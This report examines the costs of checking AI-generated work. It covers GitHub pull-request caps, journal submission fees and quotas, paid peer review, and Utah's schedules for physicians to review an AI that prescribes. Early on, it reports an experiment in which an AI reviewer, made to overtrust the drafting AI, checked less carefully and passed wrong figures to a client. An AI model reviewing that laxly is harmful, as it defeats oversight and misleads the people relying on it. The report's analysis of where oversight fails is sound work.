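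Reviewers need the authority to block a change, or they may find an error and be unable to stop it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which records a rejection but lets the change proceed, from an effective gate, which blocks it. Jarmak would hold people responsible only for what they can control. A company that holds reviewers responsible for changes they can't block can blame them for errors but can't rely on them to stop those errors.

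Reviewers may also check less carefully if they trust the source too much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer was led to overestimate the reliability of the AI that wrote the drafts. The reviewer worked faster and let wrong figures through to the client. A manager who measured only the time per review would have counted this as an improvement. People may react differently from the AI reviewer.

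Skilled staff and a review process aren't enough either. Frey describes an emergency court motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, that contained invented citations. The firm's review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is nominal, since the AI may be very good. An employer can test the reviewer by slipping in outputs with known errors. A reviewer who catches 45 out of 50 is clearly checking the outputs, but if the reviewer catches only three, the employer is paying for very little checking.

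### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) gives the schedule for physicians' checks, which become less frequent as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | Physician's task | Chance to stop a wrong prescription |
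|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | Yes, before the AI issues it |
| 101 to 500 | Review decisions afterward | No, but the physician can correct it later |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample | No, and the physician can correct only the errors in the sample |

Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week, each review takes six minutes, and the weekly sample contains 20 patients. The physician would work 20 hours a week during the first two stages, which would last two and a half weeks. After that, the work would drop to two hours a week.

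Frequent errors should show up early. If the AI made a particular mistake with one patient in 20, a physician would expect to see it about five times among the first 100 patients. If it affected one in 1,000, the chance of it occurring at all among the first 500 would be only 39%. At 20 patients a week, the physician would then need an average of 50 weeks to see a case, by which time about ten patients would have received the wrong prescription. This assumes the physician recognizes the mistake on sight.

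Even a large sample can miss errors. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy and the AI doesn't ask, the physician may see nothing wrong in the record. A sample of prescriptions also leaves out anyone the AI wrongly refused to treat. And if the company updates its model after the 500th patient, the early reviews are weaker evidence of how the new version behaves. A sensible schedule would return to full review for a while after a major update.

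The main argument for reducing the checks is that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should do limited harm. Reviewing every prescription in full would also take physicians' time that other patients may need more.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers riskier drugs, including ones for diabetes and depression, but only renewals of existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a schedule in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. With ten drug classes, physicians would have to check 2,500 renewals in advance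 under Dinsmore's version, instead of 250.

Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, $4 buys two minutes, which could hardly cover a careful review of every renewal. If the physician reviewed only 10% of renewals, the fees from ten would pay for 20 minutes on one. The pharmacist or the patient would be the next person who could catch an error in the other nine.

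## Limits, fees and penalties for submitters

An employer can decide how much AI output its staff have to check. Maintainers and editors have less control, because strangers decide how much to send them. They can limit how much each person may send, charge for submissions, or penalize careless submissions.

| Method | What the recipient has to know | Careful senders it may shut out | How careless senders get around it |
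|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Which submissions come from the same person | People with many good submissions, and newcomers if only regulars are exempt | Extra accounts, or other people who submit for them |
| Fee | Whether the sender has paid, and roughly what a check costs | People with little money | Paying, if the prize is large enough |
| Penalty | Who sent a submission, and whether that person was careless | People whose honest work looks careless | A new account |

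### GitHub's caps on pull requests

In February 2026, GitHub (2026) let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the project's code directly. In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests a non-collaborator may have open in a project at once. Later that month, it also let maintainers stop outsiders from opening issues, the posts in which people report bugs and request features, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2026).

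Maintainers can set the cap anywhere from 1 to 1,000 and exempt people they trust. Drafts don't count toward the cap, but pull requests from a person's AI agent do.

The cap limits how many pull requests someone can have open at once, not how many they can send in a month. Suppose the cap is three and maintainers close each bad pull request after six hours, about the median for the flagged slop that Raskin and colleagues studied. A persistent sender could then submit twelve a day. If the maintainers took a month to close each one, the same sender could submit only three a month. The cap therefore gives the least protection to maintainers who clear their queue quickly. It also applies to each project or organization separately, so it doesn't stop anyone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects.

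GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of three projects who welcome the cap, but gives no figures on its effect. The number of pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop hardly changed between May and July, although GitHub introduced the cap in mid-June. This is weak evidence that the cap doesn't work, since many of those projects may not have turned it on.

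Without a cap, maintainers mostly deal with slop after it arrives. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found that closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure, at 48.4%. The Vitest project labels pull requests that seem to come entirely from an AI agent and closes them after three days unless a person responds.

### Making senders choose

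GitHub argues that a cap also makes contributors decide which of their changes most deserve a review. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, works out this effect for scientific papers. Suppose an author has *M* manuscripts, each with a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a journal lets the author submit *K* of them. If the author picks the best ones, their average value is expected to be:

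1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1))

If an author has ten manuscripts and can submit only two, the best two average 0.86, compared with 0.5 if the author sent all ten. If AI helps the author write twenty, the best two average 0.93, and reviewers still have only two papers to read.

The editor doesn't have to judge quality or detect AI, but authors must be able to rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence that authors are better at ranking their papers than at estimating their chances of acceptance. At one large computer science conference, authors' median estimate was 70%, while the conference accepted about 25% of papers. At ICML, however, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

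A cap on submissions improves their quality only if the sender has something good to choose from. Someone who has ten AI-generated patches they haven't read, and is allowed to send two, will still send slop, though less of it.

Several journals adopted submission caps in 2026. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in any 24-month period. *California Management Review* already had caps, found them insufficient, and added a submission fee in September.

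Joint papers complicate these rules. If a paper counts toward every author's limit, a professor with eight students may reach the limit before all the students have submitted. If it counts only toward the submitter's limit, as on arXiv, a group can get around the rule by taking turns submitting. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) proposes a "harmonic" quota for co-authored work. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, whose submissions had tripled in a year, adopted a version of it in July.

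### Closed projects and the cost to newcomers

Some projects no longer take code from outsiders. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the maintainers of Flue and tldraw refuse outside pull requests, partly because AI usually wrote them, and prefer to have their own AI agents make the changes. A maintainer who can get an equally good patch from an agent loses little by refusing a stranger's, but the project loses a way to find its next maintainers.

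Other projects let newcomers contribute only if somebody knows them. Ghostty, a terminal program, is moving to contribution by invitation, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch system lets people contribute only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. Maintainers then assess each person once instead of assessing every pull request, but a beginner who can't contribute has few ways to become known.

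Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) announced that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission to propose a new feature or a major restructuring of the Godot game engine's code, though beginners can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. The Foundation explains that reviewers accept tedious work because they may be teaching a future maintainer, and that they lose this reward when a contributor simply passes the feedback to an AI model.

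GitHub concedes that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. Since late October, maintainers have been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged from the cap. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, criticizes projects for now judging who sent the code instead of what it contains. Its example is a bot in the Transformers project that checks for warning signs such as a new account or an unusual number of copied projects within 24 hours.

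The article favors reasons that anyone can verify without knowing the sender, such as a failed build or a duplicate. Relying on these would be fairer but would probably miss most slop. In the cases that Raskin and colleagues collected, maintainers seldom gave either reason, though they often gave no reason at all. Reading the code would catch more slop, but maintainers are trying to reduce that work.

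How much a beginner loses depends on the rule. A beginner with one careful bug fix can still submit it under a cap of two pull requests. But nobody will read the fix if a bot closes pull requests from new accounts or the project doesn't accept them from strangers.

A good record doesn't make a submitter safe. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that projects already trusted. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, initially exempted nobody from the limit on open pull requests for the mapping software GRASS, so that the limit would still apply if somebody hijacked a regular contributor's account.

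### Flat fees and refundable deposits

With a fee, the recipient doesn't have to know anything about the sender's record. Take the earlier bug report example and value each hour at $50. A valid report is then worth $1,000 to its sender, costs $10 to write with AI, and costs the recipient $100 to check. Without a fee, sending it makes sense if the chance that it is valid is above 1%. A flat fee of $100 raises the threshold to 11%:

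Chance × $1,000 = $10 + $100

With a refundable deposit of $100, the sender loses the money only if the report is invalid:

Chance × $1,000 = $10 + (1 − chance) × $100

The threshold is now 10%, so the deposit deters weak reports almost as well as the fee. It also costs good senders much less. Someone whose reports are valid half the time loses an average of $50 per report instead of $100.

The recipient, however, gets nothing for checking valid reports and has a financial reason to reject them. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as valid. With a $100 deposit on each of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner claimed to have found in curl, the project would have had to return $500 if only confirmed vulnerabilities counted as valid, or $4,100 if ordinary bugs counted too.

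*The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) adds that a refund doesn't help an author who can't afford the fee upfront. Charging only for accepted papers would solve that problem but barely deter weak submissions, because an author with almost no chance of acceptance would expect to pay almost nothing.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) argues that when authors pay nothing to submit, publishers have to recover the cost of peer review through publication charges or subscriptions. Published authors and libraries therefore help pay for handling rejected papers.

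Submission fees are already common at the top economics journals. Fourie examined 500 ranked journals and found that 113 charged one, with a median of $143. Of the top 50, 34 charged a fee, compared with one of the bottom 50.

A fee may just send papers to other journals. Fourie calculates that if authors resubmit half of all rejected papers after each rejection, and try at most five journals, a paper is submitted an average of 1.94 times. If they resubmit every rejected paper until they run out of journals, it is submitted five times. A fee reduces reviewers' total work only if authors give up sooner, try fewer journals, or choose journals that ask for fewer reviews.

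### IJCAI's charge for additional papers

IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference, charged $100 per submission. According to IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a paper was exempt if none of its authors appeared on any other submission.

This rule makes the second paper the most expensive. An author with one paper pays nothing if the co-authors have no other submissions. If the author joins a second paper, both papers lose the exemption, and the total fee rises from zero to $200. A third paper adds only $100. A student's only paper also loses the exemption if the supervisor is an author of another submission.

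Three six-hour reviews would cost about $1,250 at the academic wage that Aczel and colleagues used, so the fee covers about 8% of the cost of reviewing. It is also small compared with the $980 that members attending the conference paid for early registration. It probably deters people who submit many papers with little chance of acceptance more than people with two serious papers. The money goes to reviewers as registration discounts.

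In *The Price of Peer Review?*, Zachariah (2025) objects that students who can't pay lose the feedback that helps them learn, and asks why reviewers are still overloaded if everyone who submits has to review.

### Who a fee keeps out

Suppose 200 authors each have one manuscript, and publication is worth $2,000 to each of them. Half the manuscripts are strong, with a 40% chance of acceptance, and half are weak, with a 5% chance. Submitting is then worth an average of $800 for a strong manuscript and $100 for a weak one, so a $150 fee would deter only the weak submissions.

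Suppose that a fifth of the authors in each group are so short of money that one dollar matters as much to them as ten dollars do to the others. The fee feels like $1,500 to them, so even those with strong papers don't submit. The table assumes that every submission gets 18 hours of review.

| Policy | Strong papers | Weak papers | Reviewer hours | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 100 | 100 | 3,600 | 45 |
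| $150 for everyone | 80 | 0 | 1,440 | 32 |
| $150, free for poorer authors | 100 | 20 | 2,160 | 41 |
| $150, but $20 for poorer authors | 100 | 0 | 1,800 | 40 |

A full waiver brings back the 20 strong papers, but also 20 weak ones. A reduced fee of $20, which feels like $200 to poorer authors, brings back only the strong ones. To set that fee, the journal has to know who is poor and how much the fee matters to them. Fourie found 88 journals with waivers for authors in low-income countries but only 18 with a student rate, so an unfunded student in a rich country may often have to pay in full.

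The example also assumes that authors know their chances of acceptance. If those with weak papers believed they had a 30% chance, they would expect to gain $600 and would pay the $150 fee. Because authors overestimate their chances so much, a fee may need to be much higher to deter them, which would exclude more authors who cannot afford it.

Lawford compares a fee with a cap when both leave reviewers the same number of papers. If everyone reacts to the fee in the same way, the fee works better, because an author with three excellent papers can send all three. A cap can work better if some authors are more sensitive to the fee. For example, suppose each author has eight manuscripts, and a fee matters twice as much to half the authors as to the rest. A fee that cuts submissions to an average of two per author shuts out the more sensitive half, while the others send four papers each, with an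 average value of 0.75. With a cap of two per author, everyone can submit and the average value is 0.83.

The comparison assumes that poorer authors' manuscripts are as good as richer authors'. If AI helps everyone write more manuscripts, the journal must charge a higher fee to keep its workload constant, and more authors may drop out.

### Fees that rise with size

A flat fee doesn't reflect how long a submission takes to check, so patent offices charge extra for larger applications. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). After the office introduced its claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A smaller application therefore isn't necessarily easier to check, and AI makes it easy to rewrite a text to fit any fee formula.

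Size-based fees could also restore a filter that AI has weakened. In the earlier example from Achim's model, a weak researcher gains 10 units by imitating a strong one, at a cost of 3, so a fee of at least 7 for the broader scope removes the incentive to imitate. In an example with two types of researcher, Achim finds that such fees can do as well as an editor who sees quality directly, once production costs are low enough.

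Achim also summarizes a model by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), in which the right fees can prevent the losses that an AI-driven rise in submissions would otherwise cause. In Atasu (2026), *AI and Publication Commons*, the best policy depends on whether a journal can detect AI use. If it can, a submission fee, an extra fee for using AI, and pay for reviewers together produce the best possible outcome. If it can't, the journal can offer a separate track with AI-assisted review, designed so that authors who used AI choose it.

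A fee on AI-assisted bug reports would be hard to justify. Liu and colleagues found that reports with visible AI involvement were about as likely to be valid as others, so the fee would charge people who use AI carefully for the mistakes of those who don't.

Naito's Flow-by-Flow proposal charges people in time instead of money. It has three parts:

1. A score estimates how much work a submission will take from features that a program can count. It divides each feature by the typical value in the field, ignores those below the typical value, and multiplies the rest. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references would score 8 if all three had equal weight.
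2. The institution caps the hours that reviewers work in each period.
3. People with verified identities can send a limited number of ordinary submissions directly to the queue. For each larger or additional one, a verified person first has to spend time waiting.

Naito chose waiting because a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people. But Naito acknowledges that a rich company could hire people to wait. Unlike a fee, waiting also raises no money for reviewing.

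The cap on hours protects reviewers from overwork, but the queue can still grow without limit. In Naito's simulations, the proposal postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding and equipping reviewers. For comparison, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. In most runs, the proposal's advantage disappeared if people learned to get around the rules within about six years. The simulations use assumed numbers, and nobody has yet tested the score against actual review times.

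### Penalties and new accounts

Unlike a fee, a penalty costs careful senders nothing as long as the recipient judges them correctly. Its deterrent effect depends on two quantities:

Expected penalty = chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a recipient wants a penalty to deter careless reports as strongly as a $100 fee would. If the recipient catches every careless sender, a $100 penalty is enough. The penalty has to be $500 if the recipient catches one in five, and $5,000 if the recipient catches one in 50.

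To catch a careless sender, the recipient has to show that the sender didn't check the submission, which is harder than showing that it is wrong. Suppose 250 out of 1,000 pull requests are careless. Maintainers who judge by appearance might catch 200 of them but also punish the senders of 30 careful ones, so 13% of the penalties would be unjust. If they instead required clear proof, such as chatbot remarks left in the text, they might catch only 25 but punish nobody unfairly. The penalty would then have to be eight times as large to deter carelessness as much.

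A ban does little to submitters who don't value future submissions or can easily get a new identity. A year's ban from a major conference could do real damage to a professor, who can't easily publish under another name, but a stranger on GitHub may be able to open another account in minutes. Godot automatically bans autonomous AI agents, which removes the account but doesn't necessarily stop its owner from submitting again.

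The restrictions on newcomers make bans more effective. If new accounts have to wait three months before they can contribute freely, a banned person who starts again loses at least that long, unless they had already prepared a spare account. Projects therefore can't easily exempt honest beginners from the wait without making it easier for banned people to return.

Journals and conferences can also take away a person's right to have work reviewed. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit each author to three submissions a year, with no more than two desk rejections. The limit deters careless papers without anyone having to prove carelessness, but it may also discourage an honest author from trying an unusual idea. IJCAI's *Call For Papers (Survey Track)* warns that people who break its submission rules may lose their current submissions without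 further review and be barred from submitting to a limited number of future conferences. Such penalties also hurt co-authors who did nothing wrong, as happened at ICML.

Courts sometimes make lawyers liable for the cost of checking their work. This kind of liability fits the harm more closely because careless senders pay for the hours they wasted. But somebody has to identify the sender, record the hours and collect the money, and a volunteer maintainer could hardly sue a stranger abroad over two hours of work. Charging only the actual cost also deters too little when most careless senders aren't caught. If the recipient catches one in five careless reports and bills $100 for each, the average charge per careless report is $20.

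A deposit would make penalties much easier to collect, since the recipient already holds the money, and a banned sender who opened a new account would have to pay a second deposit. To protect honest beginners, the recipient could return the deposit for any report that was wrong but showed signs of real work. But the chance of being caught would still matter, because careless senders would get their money back whenever the recipient couldn't prove carelessness.

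## Paying the people who check

Even if limits and penalties stopped every careless submission, somebody would still have to check the good ones. Paying checkers moves part of the cost to whoever pays them and may persuade more people to help, but it doesn't reduce the work.

### Who could pay

There are three arguments for making somebody pay for checking: they benefit from it, they caused the need for it, or they can afford it. The second argument is strongest for submitters, since they decide what to send. Submission fees can help pay reviewers, though some people can't afford them. In 2015 the journal *Scientific Reports* ran a month-long trial in which authors could pay $750 for a decision within three weeks. Times Higher Education wrote that an outside company paid the referees a reported $100 per review. About 150 of the journal's editors pledged to resign if it made the scheme permanent.

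AI companies share the responsibility because their products created much of the checking work. GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, accepts a responsibility to help maintainers and has done so mostly by adding controls on pull requests. The largest AI companies could afford to pay, and their own products depend on open-source software. But a charge on AI use would also fall on careful users and miss anyone who runs a free model on their own computer.

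Firms that use open-source software benefit the most from it. Zorz cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without it. Most users never pay, because they get the software anyway. Suppose a year of maintenance costs $100,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 firms. Together the firms gain $1 million in value, but a firm that paid for the maintenance alone would lose $99,000. Nobody bought a support contract during curl's pause, which fits this pattern.

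Governments can avoid the problem by taxing everyone. Taxpayers didn't create the checking work, but they benefit from secure software and reliable science, and they already fund much of peer review through the salaries of researchers at public universities. Officials would still have to choose which of thousands of projects to fund, and they know little about most of them.

Publishers are the obvious candidates to pay for reviews of scientific papers, since they sell what the reviewers check. Shah (2026) argues in *Sustainability of Scholarly Labour in a Billion‐Dollar Publishing Industry* that publishers profit from unpaid reviewing and can afford to pay for it. If Elsevier's 4.2 million manuscripts led to 140 reviews per 100 submissions, as Aczel and colleagues' assumptions imply, paying £220 for each review would cost about £1.3 billion, nearly half the revenue of the RELX division that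 includes Elsevier. The true cost would be lower because editors now reject more papers without review, but even half that sum would be hard to cover without higher prices or much lower profits.

### Trials of paid peer review

Paying referees can speed up their reviews. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. With a six-week deadline, the median referee took 48 days. A four-week deadline cut this to 36 days, and adding a $100 reward for meeting it cut the time to 28. Referees in the fourth group knew that the journal would publish their turnaround times. This saved only two or three days overall, but had a larger effect on tenured professors.

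The shorter deadline therefore saved more time than the cash did, and it cost nothing. None of the three changes had much effect on the quality of the reports or on how many referees agreed to review.

Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, tested a larger payment at the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between ordinary invitations and invitations that offered $250 for a review. The journal *Biology Open* went further by signing contracts with a pool of reviewers in advance. It gave them four working days per paper and paid £220 for each review that was on time and good enough. The journal piloted this system in late 2024 and made it standard in spring 2025.

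The table shows the results of the medical trial and of *Biology Open*'s first year after the pilot. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* describes that year.

| | *Critical Care Medicine*, unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, £220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
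| Accepted reviews completed | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Time taken | 12 days per review | 11 days per review | 37.7 working days to first decision | 5.5 working days to first decision |
| Quality, as rated by editors | 75 out of 100 | 75 out of 100 | More low-scoring reviews | Fewer low-scoring reviews |

The results for *Critical Care Medicine* are better evidence of the effect of money alone, because the offer was the only planned difference between the two groups. The difference in acceptance could easily be chance, as Cotton, Alam and colleagues note in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*. The difference in finished reviews is clearer, with 50% of invitations that offered payment leading to one, compared with 42% of those that didn't.

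The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. At the unpaid rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175, so each of the 31 additional reviews cost around $1,650. Most of the money went to people who would have done the review for free. The editors would have needed about 74 more invitations to get 206 reviews without paying.

Whether this is wasteful depends on why the journal pays. If it only wants more reviews, it should probably send the invitations. If it wants to stop relying on free labor, paying people who would have helped anyway serves that aim. Even then, $250 for a typical six-hour review is only about $42 an hour, well below the academic wage that Aczel and colleagues used.

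*Biology Open*'s results are much more impressive but harder to interpret. The journal introduced payment together with contracts, a tight deadline and a graded review, and Chetty and colleagues' results suggest that the deadline alone would have saved a lot of time. People who sign up in advance for paid reviewing are also more likely to accept an invitation than people who haven't signed up. Papers weren't randomly assigned to paid or unpaid review, either. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that papers stayed on unpaid review if nobody in the pool had the right expertise, or if they came from a sister journal whose reviewers had no contract. Experts on unusual topics may take longer to find in any system.

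Daniel Gorelick edits the journal and helped design the scheme, so he has an interest in its success. He told Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, that editors now invite three people to get a successful review, down from nine. The acceptance and completion rates in the table imply about 1.5 invitations per review, down from about five, so he may be counting invitations for the two reviews that a paper usually needs.

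The journal grades every review. If a review is poor, the reviewer gets no money and no further invitations. Gorelick also accepts only reviewers who finished their PhDs at least five years ago, because he finds that experienced scientists write better reviews. He would prefer to test applicants by comparing their reviews of an unpublished manuscript with a model review. Until the journal does that, the five-year rule shuts out many of the early-career researchers who most need the money.

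### What the trials cost

Reviewers' fees can be less than half the cost of paid review. According to *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), from the European Association of Science Editors, *Biology Open*'s pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000, of which reviewers received £16,820. The rest paid for legal advice, computer systems and staff.

Some of that money went to a second group of reviewers, who received a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three papers. This worked out to £200 per paper for a reviewer who got three and £600 for a reviewer who got one. In *Fast & Fair peer review*, Gorelick and Clark (2025) concluded from a pilot of only 20 papers that paying per paper was more cost-effective. In a public critique of the pilot, Theodora Bloom, who works for the medical publisher BMJ, and other reviewers calculated a cost of over £2,000 per manuscript but expected a permanent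 scheme to cost £500 to £1,000 per article.

*Biology Open*'s figures give a similar result. In 2025 it sent 189 papers to reviewers and published 152. Two paid reviews for each of the 189 would cost about £83,000, or £550 per published article, before staff costs. The journal has to pay for reviews of rejected papers too, so a more selective journal would have to recover more from each paper it publishes.

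### Whether money crowds out goodwill

Some people review papers as a favor to their field. If a journal offers them money, they may start to see reviewing as a badly paid job and do it less willingly, an effect economists call crowding out. If the payments later stop, the same people could refuse to work for free.

Chetty and colleagues tested whether payment damages referees' goodwill. After the journal stopped offering $100, referees who had received the offer were no slower than those who had been given only the four-week deadline. The offer also had little effect on how quickly they reviewed for other journals. At *Critical Care Medicine*, offering $250 didn't make reviewers less likely to accept invitations or lower the quality of their reviews. So there is no sign that a moderate payment from one journal damages goodwill, at least over a few months.

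A very small payment may be a nuisance. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Credit for peer review* (2018) reports that *Biology Open*'s publisher used to pay reviewers $25 but stopped at the reviewers' request, because the money wasn't worth the paperwork. Gorelick pushed for more than £220 because he wanted the payment to make people prioritize the review.

But giving one review priority delays other work. Rohlfing (2026), in *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?*, would do a paid review first and might put other reports on hold or decline unpaid invitations. If every journal paid, payment would no longer give any review priority. Reviewers would have to take the time from research or teaching instead, and Rohlfing thinks they are unlikely to do that. For example, a scientist with six spare hours a month can review one paper, whether one journal or all of them offer £220.

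This objection seems stronger than the one about goodwill, and trials at single journals can't test it. A publisher could learn more by paying reviewers at all the journals in a small field for a year and checking whether the total number of reviews goes up.

### Paying finders and paying maintainers

Money for open-source security often goes to the people who find flaws. curl's bug bounty paid them about $1,150 for each of its 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. At a confirmation rate of 15%, those 87 came from about 580 reports. If each report took two to eight hours to check, as Robinson estimated for maintainers in general, checking them all took about 1,200 to 4,600 hours.

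A May 2025 version of the donation page for ESLint, which finds mistakes in JavaScript code, listed rates of $80 an hour for reviewers and $50 for committers. At $80 an hour, checking curl's reports would have cost between $93,000 and $370,000, not including the bounties or the work of fixing flaws. A donor who doubled the bounties would probably have increased the amount of checking without paying for any of it.

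Germany's federally funded Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance more directly. Founded in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, it had invested more than €20 million in about 60 projects by the end of 2024. Most of this money pays for agreed tasks, such as improving security or replacing outdated code, on software that many other programs depend on. The agency has also started a fellowship that pays maintainers to look after several projects, which can include the routine work of answering reports and reviewing changes. The fellowship is closer to what an overloaded maintainer needs, because nobody can specify in advance which bug reports will arrive.

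AI companies have given more computing than wages. The $35 million Anthropic offered in August was in credits, and its OSS Scanner reports its findings to projects for free. Credits can pay for an AI model to sort reports or draft a fix, but a maintainer can't use them to cut back on a day job. Free scans help users if maintainers have time to deal with the results, but otherwise they add to the backlog.

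Cash grants can be small. In July, ESLint (2026) announced that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code reviews, would donate $1,000 a month for maintenance and development. At $80 an hour, that pays for 12.5 hours of a reviewer's time each month.

The money is also unevenly distributed. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. The Linux Foundation spends its money on many things besides maintainers, so the difference in revenue doesn't measure the difference in paid checking. Still, a company that donates to the best-known foundation may do little for the library it depends on.

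### Why ESLint stopped paying outside contributors

ESLint also paid people outside its team until November 2026. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) explains that the project began setting money aside for them in 2022, at first $1,000 a month and later 10% of its monthly income. People could earn it by making a substantial code change, improving documentation, or helping with users' questions.

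| Year | Paid to outside contributors |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $7,900 |
| 2023 | $4,500 |
| 2024 | $14,100 |
| 2025 | $24,680 |

The ESLint team considered the program a success. Most first-time contributors hadn't known about the money, but it encouraged people to come back, and some eventually joined the team. The team ended the program because AI-generated pull requests made it harder to reserve for human contributions, not because of the growing expense.

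ESLint's *AI policy* already ruled out payment for work done primarily by AI. To apply that rule, the team had to judge how much of each contribution a person had made, which is often impossible to tell from the code. The rule also gave contributors a financial reason to hide their use of AI.

If ESLint had paid for every useful change, whether a person or AI wrote it, it would have rewarded work that AI had made faster. At $100 per change, for example, a contributor who needs five hours earns $20 an hour. If AI cuts the work to 15 minutes, the contributor earns $400 an hour and has a good reason to send many more changes. Each change still takes a reviewer two hours, which costs the project $160 at $80 an hour. Paying per contribution made sense when projects were short of people to write code, but the shortage is now of reviewers.

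Chiang argues that outsiders should do more of the reviewing, and that projects should count both reviewing and writing tests that reproduce a problem as contributions. A project could instead pay for this work, but payment per review has a similar weakness. Someone who asks an AI model to write a review for *Biology Open* could earn £220 in a few minutes. The journal is better protected than ESLint was because it chooses its reviewers in advance and grades their work, though the grading takes an editor's time. The trials by Chetty and Cotton and their colleagues ended before AI could write a convincing review of most papers, so the finding that payment didn't lower quality may no longer hold.

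Paying by the hour avoids rewarding volume, but the project has to trust people to report their hours honestly. This is easier with a few long-standing maintainers than with strangers.

### A budget for one project

A hypothetical project receives 200 security reports a year, about four a week. If 15% describe real vulnerabilities, the project has 30 to repair and publish, which we assume takes ten hours each. The table shows the total cost at $80 an hour for Robinson's range of two to eight hours per report, using the formula from the beginning of this report to calculate the hours.

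| Checking time per report | Checking | Repair | Total | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 400 hours | 300 hours | 700 hours | $56,000 |
| 4 hours | 800 hours | 300 hours | 1,100 hours | $88,000 |
| 8 hours | 1,600 hours | 300 hours | 1,900 hours | $152,000 |

The middle estimate is a little over half a full-time job. It leaves out ordinary bugs. If 80 of the 200 reports described such bugs, a share similar to curl's, and each took three hours to fix, they would add 240 hours, or $19,200. The table also leaves out pull requests, taxes and the cost of administering the money.

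CodeRabbit's $12,000 annual donation to ESLint would cover about 14% of the middle estimate of $88,000. Apache's entire 2024 income would cover 27 projects at that level, and Apache has hundreds. For a large company that depends on the software, $88,000 is less than the cost of one engineer. The sums are therefore small compared with what users gain, but far more than most projects receive.

The number of reports matters as much as the time each one takes. If reports doubled and nothing else changed, the middle estimate would rise to $176,000. A grant that covered all the work in January could cover only half by December, so a donor who wants to pay for all the checking should tie the grant to the number of reports.

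### Why money adds capacity slowly

A project that raises $88,000 still has to find someone who can judge the reports. That takes knowledge of the project, which a new reviewer has to learn from the people who are already overloaded.

Suppose a new reviewer takes five more hours of the team's time each week than they save for the first twelve weeks, then saves the team 20 hours a week. The team is 60 hours behind after twelve weeks and needs three more weeks to catch up. If the reviewer leaves after three months, the project has paid them and still has a longer backlog than it would have had without them. New reviewers also have to earn the team's trust before they can approve changes alone, which may take longer than learning the code.

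Funding adds review hours faster when it frees up people who already know the project. A maintainer who reviews reports for five hours a week in the evenings could do 20 if paid enough to cut back on another job. But few people would cut back on a job for a one-year grant of $20,000, so a smaller amount guaranteed for several years may add more hours than a larger one that runs out. Some maintainers also don't want to be paid, or already work as many hours as they can.

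Early on, ESLint tried paying a dedicated maintainer for part of their time, but the arrangement didn't work out, according to WP Tavern's *ESLint Maintainers Share Challenges of Funding Open Source Utilities through Sponsorship*. The project kept experimenting, and in ESLint's *A year of paying contributors* (2020) the team still concluded that paying people for their time was the only way to sustain the work.

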